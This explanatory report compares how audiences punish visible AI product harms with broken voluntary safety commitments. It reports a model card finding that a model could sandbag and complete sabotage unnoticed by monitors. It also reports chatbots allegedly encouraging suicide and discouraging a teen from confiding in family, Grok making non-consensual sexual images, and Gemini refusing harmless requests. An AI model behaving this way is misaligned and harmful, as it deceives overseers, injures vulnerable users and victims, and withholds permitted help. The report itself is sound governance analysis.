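# Which AI safety failures audiences punish: visible product harms compared with broken risk commitments

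## What counts as punishment, and which failures are being compared?

An AI company can get into trouble with the public in two ways. Its product can do something that anyone can see is wrong, as when Google's Gemini produced historically false pictures of people in February 2024. Or the company can break a promise about dangers that have not arisen yet, as when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing the report on its safety tests. Failures like the pictures tend to bring headlines and a hurried correction, while late safety reports mostly interest specialists. The difference matters because most of AI companies' promises about severe risks are voluntary, and fear of a bad reputation is often the only thing that enforces them.

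A *visible product harm* is a failure that people can see in an AI product's output, or in what happened to a user or victim. A *risk commitment* is a developer's public promise about how it will test for, report or limit severe future risks.

### What developers have promised

Developers have made many of their promises in *safety frameworks*, published policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. The first was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy paired each level of capability with safety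 and security measures, and Anthropic undertook to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the measures were ready. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026.

A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

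A *model card*, also called a system card, reports how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. OpenAI released Astra with one on 3 September 2026. The summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), is mostly good news, but it reports that Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. This finding is important, but readers need some background to recognise it as bad news.

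Governments turned such documents into public promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted eight commitments at the White House. The sixth commitment in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to publish a report on every significant new model they released, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company that published no report could answer that its model did not qualify. Eight more companies joined that September under different wording, which applied to models more powerful than the company's own previous best. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues,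 2025) compares the two versions. Whether failing to publish a report broke a commitment could therefore depend on which version the company had accepted.

Sixteen organisations went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). If no safeguard could keep a model below those thresholds, the signatory would not develop or deploy it. Companies could change their approach later if they explained the change in public. Four more companies signed afterwards. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework, including the French developer Mistral AI.

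Neither set of promises came with a penalty. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House also created no mechanism for checking on the companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements quiet. So even careful outside researchers cannot tell how many promises companies broke.

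More recent promises have a similar design. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, ends a summary of the terms with the words "police yourselves". California is an exception. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a breach can be a legal matter as well as embarrassing.

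### How the two kinds of failure differ

| | Visible product harm | Broken risk commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Has harm occurred? | Usually | Usually not, though later harm may have become more likely |
| Is there a victim? | Often someone with a name | Nobody in particular |
| Is there a picture or quotation? | Often a screenshot | A missing or reworded document |
| Does it take expertise to see the fault? | Rarely | Often, since the reader has to know what the company promised and which models it covered |

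The last row concerns *legibility*, meaning how easily a non-expert can tell that a company broke a commitment and why the breach matters.

These differences make the comparison awkward because all four rows change together. If audiences punish offensive pictures and ignore late reports, any of the four could be the cause. The most informative cases are mixed, such as a harm that left a victim but no picture, or a governance dispute with a recognisable person at its centre. Some events also belong in both columns. For example, a developer could skip a test it had promised to run, and its chatbot could then give a user advice that injures him. The public will see the injury, but perhaps only a court or a journalist will find the skipped test.

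### Who can punish a developer, and how

An *audience* is any group whose reaction can harm a developer. Users can leave, investors can sell their shares, staff can resign and business customers can let contracts lapse. Reporters can write damaging stories, which do little harm on their own but often prompt other audiences to act. Politicians can call executives to a hearing, and regulators can open investigations and impose fines.

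A *reputational sanction* is a loss that a firm suffers because people think worse of it, as distinct from a legal penalty such as a fine or damages. The two usually arrive together, which makes them hard to measure separately. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) separates them using announcements by British financial regulators. Between 2001 and January 2011, the regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the fine in one statement, so investors learned of both at once. The researchers could therefore measure reputational loss as the fall in the firm's market value minus the fine and any compensation. On average, this loss was nearly nine times the fine. Armour and colleagues tested and ruled out the possibility that some of it was profit the firm could no longer make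 from the forbidden business.

AI cases usually mix reputational punishment with other kinds. A lawsuit over a chatbot may lead to damages, months of news coverage and a new law. Only the coverage and the effects of people's lower opinion of the firm count as reputational.

### Five measures of punishment

"Backlash" is too loose a word for comparing cases. Five measures do better:

- speed: how soon after the failure became public the developer paid any cost;
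- size: how many users, staff, contracts or dollars it lost;
- duration: how long the loss lasted before business returned to normal;
- change in the product: whether the developer withdrew, patched or restricted it;
- change in the developer's practice: whether it now tests, staffs, reports or decides on releases differently.

A case can score high on one measure of punishment and low on another. For example, a company can switch off an embarrassing feature within a day, lose almost no customers and go on testing its products as before. For anyone who hopes that reputation will enforce safety, a change in how the company works matters most because it also affects the next model, but it is the hardest measure to observe from outside.

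For companies with listed shares, the usual measure of size is the *abnormal return*, a share's return minus the return expected from the market's movement over the same period:

AR = R − E(R)

Here R is the share's actual return and E(R) is its expected return. For short periods, EventStudyTools' *Expected return models* recommends the market model, which estimates E(R) from how the share usually moves with the market. If a share falls 4% on a day when the market's decline predicts a 1% fall, the abnormal return is −3%. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains that the method assumes rational investors put news into prices immediately. An abnormal return cannot show why investors sold. They may expect fines or lost customers, or be reacting to other news from the same day.

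### Salience and seriousness

*Salience* is how readily a failure draws and holds attention. It can differ greatly from *seriousness*, which is the failure's expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size).

Suppose a chatbot insults 10,000 users and each insult does $50 of harm, for a certain total of $500,000. Another developer skips a safety test it had promised to run, which raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The expected harm from skipping the test is $10 million, twenty times as much. But each insulted user has a screenshot to share, while there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that skipping the test adds no visible harm.

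The weak point is the figure of 1 in 1,000. If skipping the test raised the chance of disaster by less than 1 in 20,000, the insults would be the more serious failure, and nobody has a reliable way to tell those two probabilities apart. It is also easy to exaggerate the harm of a broken promise by counting the whole disaster against it. Only the added risk counts, and for some breaches it is close to zero. Anthropic (2023) keeps a public record of changes to its policy, where it admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Anthropic judged that this and a few other lapses posed minimal risk, which is credible for a three-day delay.

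### Four explanations

Audiences might punish a developer more for a visible product harm than for a broken risk commitment. The simplest explanation is salience, meaning that people react to what they notice. If that is right, they should punish a failure with a picture more than an equally dangerous one without, and a vivid failure that did little damage more than a dull one that put many people at risk.

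Another possible explanation is that punishment depends on whether the victims can hurt the company financially. Customers can leave and investors can sell their shares, but a *third party*, someone the firm harmed who is not its customer, investor or supplier, can do neither. In the British data, share prices fell when a firm had wronged its customers or investors and did not react when it had wronged third parties. Severe AI risks fall largely on third parties, so this explanation predicts weak punishment for broken risk commitments. It also predicts weak punishment for some very visible harms, such as a faked sexual image of a woman who never used the product. Such cases are a good test because salience would predict strong punishment for them.

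Punishment may also depend on how easily audiences can assign blame. When a chatbot insults someone, critics can point to one product and one maker. To blame a company for breaking a risk commitment, they have to show what it promised and that the promise covered the case. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. As Williams and Freund point out, even Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause in a footnote. People still disagree about how firm that promise ever was. If ease of blame is what counts, breaking a clear promise in an obvious way should hurt a developer even when there is no victim or picture.

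The remaining explanation is that audiences may be right to care less about broken safety frameworks. If a framework constrains a company very little, following it protects nobody and breaking it does little harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's assessment of the leading developers, concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth". In the assessment of twelve frameworks, a company that copied every best practice of its peers would score only 54%, which is still triple the current median.

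This argument applies well to a missed deadline but less well to a missing report. Outsiders know that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor only through OpenAI's published finding. If the company had withheld the card, they could not have told whether the results were reassuring or alarming. Williams and Freund also thought the promise to pause, though doubtful, had some effect, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn heavy public scrutiny while the promise stood. If audiences ignore breaches because the commitments were empty, specialists with no stake in the matter should be just as unmoved by most of them. Where those specialists are alarmed and everyone else is silent, the indifference needs another explanation.

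## How fast and how hard do audiences react when a product visibly fails?

In February 2024, pictures generated by Gemini embarrassed Google but injured nobody. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Since October 2024, families have been suing chatbot makers over suicides. These failures were all easy to see and led to product changes, but Google's, the least harmful, got the fastest and most complete correction.

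### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google added an image tool to its Gemini app at the beginning of February. Complaints surged on Wednesday 21 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Gemini's images included black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned Nazi-era German soldier (Michigan Public, 2024, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*). Gemini also often refused to draw white people. Conservative commentators and Musk accused Google of anti-white bias.

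On Thursday morning, about a day after the complaints spread, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. On Friday, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

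Albergotti (2024) pointed out that critics had attacked other companies' image tools for drawing mostly white people in professional jobs. Google seems to have tuned its own tool to avoid the same criticism, and to have embarrassed itself in a different way as a result.

The criticism soon spread to Gemini's written answers. Albergotti reported that in one answer the chatbot treated whether Musk or Hitler had done society more harm as an open question. On Tuesday 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable".

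By then the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had dropped sharply. They had fallen 5.4% since the pause, a loss of $96.9 billion, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. The S&P 500 lost 0.3% over the same days. If Alphabet would otherwise have moved in line with the index, its abnormal return was

AR = −5.4% − (−0.3%) = −5.1%

Alphabet lost about $92 billion of its $1.798 trillion market value. Measured against the Nasdaq, which fell 0.6%, the abnormal return is −4.8%, a loss of $86 billion. The market moved so little that a better estimate of Alphabet's usual sensitivity to it would hardly change the result.

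It is less clear that the pictures caused the fall. Alphabet lost around $90 billion in market value on Monday 26 February (Dan-Awoh, 2024, *Alphabet, Google's parent company, faces $90 billion market value fall*). The pictures and the pause were several days old by then, and event studies assume that investors react to news at once. Investors may have needed the weekend to think, or they may have been reacting to something newer, such as the criticism of Gemini's written answers.

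Many investors were also worried about competition. Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings* quotes an analyst, Ben Reitzes, who warned that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI" just as AI was about to change how they search. OpenAI had unveiled its video generator Sora on 15 February. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, thought that Google had lost its head start in AI. On this reading, investors saw the pictures as evidence that Google was falling behind and cared little whether anyone was offended.

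A fall of this size was not unusual for Alphabet either. Prices in Convextrade's *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2024* show that the shares fell almost 9% from their January high by the end of that month, mostly after quarterly results and before the complaints about Gemini's pictures.

Alphabet's shares recovered the whole loss within about five weeks of the pause. Fox Business' figure implies a price of about $144 before the fall. The shares reached their low for the year, $131.40, on 6 March and ended the month at $150.93. Gemini itself may have helped the recovery, because the shares jumped on 18 March after news of talks about putting it in the iPhone, according to Axios' *Apple, Google stocks jump on reported talks of iPhone/Gemini AI partnership* (2024).

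Google had planned to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it did not start letting users generate pictures of people again until the end of August 2024, six months after the pause. Paying subscribers got access first, and Google did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

Pichai's memo promised structural changes, better launch processes and more "red-teaming", which means trying to make a product misbehave before its release. Outsiders cannot check how much of this happened, but Google still released Gemini 2.5 Pro thirteen months later without its safety report.

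Google paid no fine over the pictures, and nobody had an injury to sue over. Any loss Google suffered from them was therefore a reputational sanction, which makes this the clearest of the cases.

### Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, five months after an outcry over the chatbot's antisemitic posts. Users of X, Musk's social network, could now ask Grok to undress the person in a photograph, and Grok would post the result on X. Most of the dates below come from Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*.

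- **3 January:** Reuters reported a "flood of nearly nude images of real people", some of them minors. India's technology ministry sent X a formal notice.
- **5 January:** Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain itself. A European Commission spokesperson called the images illegal and "disgusting".
- **8 January:** The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.
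- **9 January:** xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying users.
- **10 and 11 January:** Indonesia blocked Grok, the first country to do so, and Malaysia followed a day later.
- **12 January:** Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- **14 January:** California's governor asked the state's attorney general to investigate xAI. X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing.

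The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of them were images of child sexual abuse.

Even so, xAI took six days after Reuters' report to make its first change and eleven to make a broader one, whereas Google had taken one day. The first change was also weak because it didn't apply to paying users. Virginia's attorney general later argued in a lawsuit that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable".

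The second change had gaps too. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

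The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, disputes this account. In its reply, reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), it calls such content "abhorrent", blames "bad actors" who misused the tool, and says it tightened protections promptly.

The images drew a fierce reaction from the press and from governments on several continents, as the salience explanation predicts. If only customers and investors could punish a developer, xAI would probably have faced little punishment, because most of the victims were third parties and some of the paying customers were making the images. The reaction did not obviously drive customers away, and xAI had no listed shares in January 2026, so there was no share price to measure.

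### Public anger and legal power

Public anger and regulators' powers both pushed xAI to act, but the order of events suggests that legal power achieved more. In the first week, xAI faced bad press, angry politicians, requests for explanations and an order to preserve documents, and it responded with the paywall. Over the next five days, two countries cut off access to Grok, and Ofcom opened an investigation that could end in a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue. X did not restrict what Grok could do to pictures of real people until after that. Public anger was still growing that week, though, and could have produced the same result a little later.

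Malaysia offers stronger evidence because it said explicitly that Grok would stay restricted until the company put effective safeguards in place. It restored access on 23 January, after X had acted, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February, with conditions.

A regulator can get a lesser-known problem fixed without any public anger. During its investigation of X, Ofcom found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes reach pornography on the platform. The fault appeared only under specific conditions and had little to do with the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately when Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

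But regulators often need public anger before they act. Ofcom (2026) cited "deeply concerning reports" about Grok when it explained its decision to investigate. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, partly to determine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

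X had been legally required to assess such risks all along. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok in any of them. One classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Reporting failures like this seldom make news, and the Commission opened a formal case about it three weeks after the pictures made news.

Public anger has faded while the legal cases move slowly. Ofcom had issued no findings after nine months, and in October 2026 it narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

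Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In September, a judge in California refused to pause or move to Texas a proposed class action by women whom Grok users had depicted in sexual situations (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

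Those women are suing under pseudonyms. xAI asked the court to make them reveal their names, but the judge declined because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Anonymity protects them, but it also keeps their names and faces from the public, which may be one reason interest has waned.

New laws will probably outlast the anger and the lawsuits. Since 1 August, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that make non-consensual sexualised images, with fines of $500,000, and xAI failed to block the law in court, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. A European Union ban on such tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the ban, arguing that existing rules already covered the Grok case and regulators had yet to enforce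 them.

### Deaths and self-harm linked to chatbots

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to invented characters. On 22 October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and that the company had designed them to keep children hooked. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

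Character.AI said it was heartbroken and denied the allegations. On the same day it announced new safeguards, including a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide prevention line. It later introduced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. In court it argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech.

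The biggest change came a year after the lawsuit, in October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats starting 25 November. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms, and the settlement does not establish whether the chatbots caused any of the deaths.

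Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that it encouraged his suicidal thinking, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The day they sued, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A month later it introduced parental controls, which can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress. In January 2026 it began estimating which users are under 18 so it could give them a more restricted version.

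OpenAI took a harder line in court. In November 2025, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, argued that he had broken its terms of use, and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Causation is difficult to establish in these cases. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them, so a death that follows long conversations with ChatGPT is not proof that ChatGPT caused it. But the size of the group also makes the product's design very important, because if bad replies caused even one in 10,000 of those people to die by suicide, that would be at least 100 deaths.

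Meta's scandal began on 14 August 2025, the same month as the Raines' lawsuit, when Reuters published parts of an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters also reported that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man had died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that he took for a real woman.

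Politicians reacted mostly to the rules about children. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies later that month. Two weeks after the report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.

This is one of the mixed cases that help separate the explanations for punishment. An internal policy is normally as dull as a safety framework, yet the rules about children caused an uproar without a picture or a named child. They were easy to understand, and nobody needed to know anything about AI to see what was wrong with them or who had written them.

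Governments moved quickly to address chatbot harms. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven companies about their chatbots' effects on children. In October, California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from minors.

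Lawsuits against OpenAI have continued, and many of the newer ones concern adults or different kinds of harm. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Carroll's (2026) *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before the attempt. The law firm Tech Justice Law filed three more cases on 16 October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

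### Comparing the reactions

| | Gemini's pictures | Grok's images | Chatbot deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast: full withdrawal in a day | Slower: 6 days to a paywall, 11 to a broader restriction | Mixed: first safeguards on the day of Garcia's lawsuit, a ban on open-ended chats for minors after a year |
| Size | About $92 billion of market value, if the pictures caused the fall | Access to two countries and continuing legal costs; effect on custom unclear | Undisclosed settlements and a growing number of lawsuits |
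| Duration | Five weeks at most for the shares | Two to three weeks for the blocks; legal cases still open after eleven months | More than two years of litigation |
| Change in the product | Complete but temporary | Partial, with gaps | Large and lasting, mainly for minors |
| Change in practice | Promised, but hard to verify | Little that outsiders can see | Some, including procedures that California law requires |

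How much a fix would hurt the business explains the differences in speed better than how serious the failure was. Google could switch off pictures of people without much damage to its business because Gemini's other functions still worked. xAI had advertised that Grok would answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots refuse, so a proper fix meant giving up part of what set Grok apart. Character.AI could add a pop-up in a day, but barring minors from its main feature meant turning away customers.

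The size of the loss is also a poor guide to seriousness. The largest figure in the table is for the failure that hurt nobody, partly because Alphabet is a very large listed company and the others had no share price. A 5% fall in the value of a company worth $1.8 trillion is far larger than almost any damages a court could award for a death.

Changes in developers' practices are clearest in how they protect minors, where they faced lawsuits and new legislation as well as bad publicity. Changes are hardest to find where bad publicity was the only pressure. Even the changes for minors mostly address the harms that made the news. Parental controls and age checks may well protect teenagers, but they don't affect how thoroughly a developer tests its next model.

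The Raines allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to launch before a rival Google product. The *Washington Post* had reported the rushed testing in July 2024, nine months before he died. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. A group of senators wrote to the company with questions, and GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for another year.

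## What happened when developers published safety reports late or weakened their promises?

The rushed testing of GPT-4o was the subject of the second story of this kind about OpenAI in 2024. The first was about its "superalignment" team, which the company had set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

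Outsiders could not check either story, because OpenAI does not publish how it divides its computing power and only insiders knew how long the GPT-4o tests had taken. A missing safety report is easier to confirm, since anyone can look for it.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, free to anyone, without publishing anything about how it had tested the model for dangers. It had promised this kind of information three times, first in the White House commitments. In October 2023 it accepted a code of conduct that asks developers to report their systems' capabilities and limitations publicly, written by the G7 group of rich democracies. In Seoul it also agreed to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in assessing its models' risks.

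Journalists were the first to press Google. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. On 9 April *Fortune* published a fuller account, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), which set out the three promises and described an apparent violation of them. Google told the reporters that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", the same answer it had given a week earlier. It did not answer their question about whether the British or American government's AI testers had examined the model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that nobody would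 accept a car or a plane whose maker planned to look into safety after selling it.

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The six-page card did not mention outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston noticed it lacked results from important tests, such as attempts to trick the model into explaining how to make a bioweapon. He thought this suggested that Google had released the model before it finished testing and perhaps still had not finished. He also allowed for a more innocent possibility, that Google had the results and was holding them until the model left its "preview" stage. Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was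 "inaccurate", and that a more detailed report would come with the final version.

On 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card without naming them. In June it published a much longer technical report, in which it concluded that the model had not reached any of the capability thresholds in Google's safety framework, though it had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks.

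After PauseAI's members emailed their MPs, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI published the letter on 29 August, and its signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the governments and other outsiders that test each model, with dates.

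Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had checked Gemini 2.5. But it told *TIME* that it had given the institute the model only after the release. It also named three outside testers, including the research group Apollo Research. It had withheld this information from *Fortune* in April, so the letter did get Google to disclose more, five months after the release.

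The parliamentarians' requests show how loose the original promises were. The White House commitments set no deadline for a report. The first Seoul commitment was to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google said it had done that. Even PauseAI accuses Google only of breaking the spirit of that commitment. PauseAI has a stronger case on the eighth commitment, to explain how outsiders are involved, because reporters asked directly and received no answer. So the clearest breach was of a promise that sounds minor and is hard to explain briefly.

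Alphabet's share price cannot show whether investors cared. The *Fortune* article appeared on the morning of 9 April 2025. That afternoon President Trump paused most of his new tariffs for 90 days, and the S&P 500 closed 9.5% higher. Alphabet rose by nearly 10%, so its abnormal return was close to zero measured against the S&P 500 and roughly −2% measured against the Nasdaq, which gained 12%. For a company of Alphabet's size, that gap is worth tens of billions of dollars, far more than anyone would expect a late document to cost. The neighbouring dates have the same problem. Markets plunged over the tariffs on 3 April, when TechCrunch raised the missing card. On 17 April, when *Fortune* covered Bankston's criticism, a judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market.

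### OpenAI and xAI in 2025

Other developers' safety reporting also fell short that spring. OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report, because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's own reasoning models outscored GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

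This answer fits the White House commitments, which exempt models behind the frontier, but it is less convincing as reassurance about safety. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, a model it had found to pose some risks, though not enough to block its release. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were also low enough for release. In May, OpenAI partly addressed the criticism by opening a web page with its models' scores on some safety tests, including GPT-4.1's.

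The day after it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It stopped treating persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people, as a category of risk to assess before release. It also added a clause under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and make sure that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. Some governance experts praised OpenAI for explaining its process more clearly, while others were alarmed by the revision.

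Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had included an escape clause in a footnote. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided that it acknowledged the danger and pressed the American government to act. Many people who followed the company closely still believed its promise to pause was firm.

xAI's lapse was the simplest. As a signatory in Seoul, it owed a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. On 10 February it published a draft that applied only to future models it was not yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed on 10 May without a word from the company. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, noticed, and TechCrunch wrote about it. In July xAI released Grok 4 with no model card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in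 public. They knew exactly what was missing, but they also worked for xAI's competitors, which made their complaints easy to dismiss. xAI published the framework and a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a promise to pause, which was stronger than any of these. But it slightly weakened the policy by narrowing the security part of the third level of safeguards, which no longer had to protect a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made this change in the same month that it first applied that level.

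On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy in full with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has two lists of safeguards. The first contains what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The second contains what Anthropic thinks every developer should do but does not promise to do alone, such as making security strong enough to stop well-resourced governments from stealing a model's weights.

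Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could double the speed of AI progress in two situations. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained, or until its lead disappears. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are as good. Version 3.0 contains no promise to delay in the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

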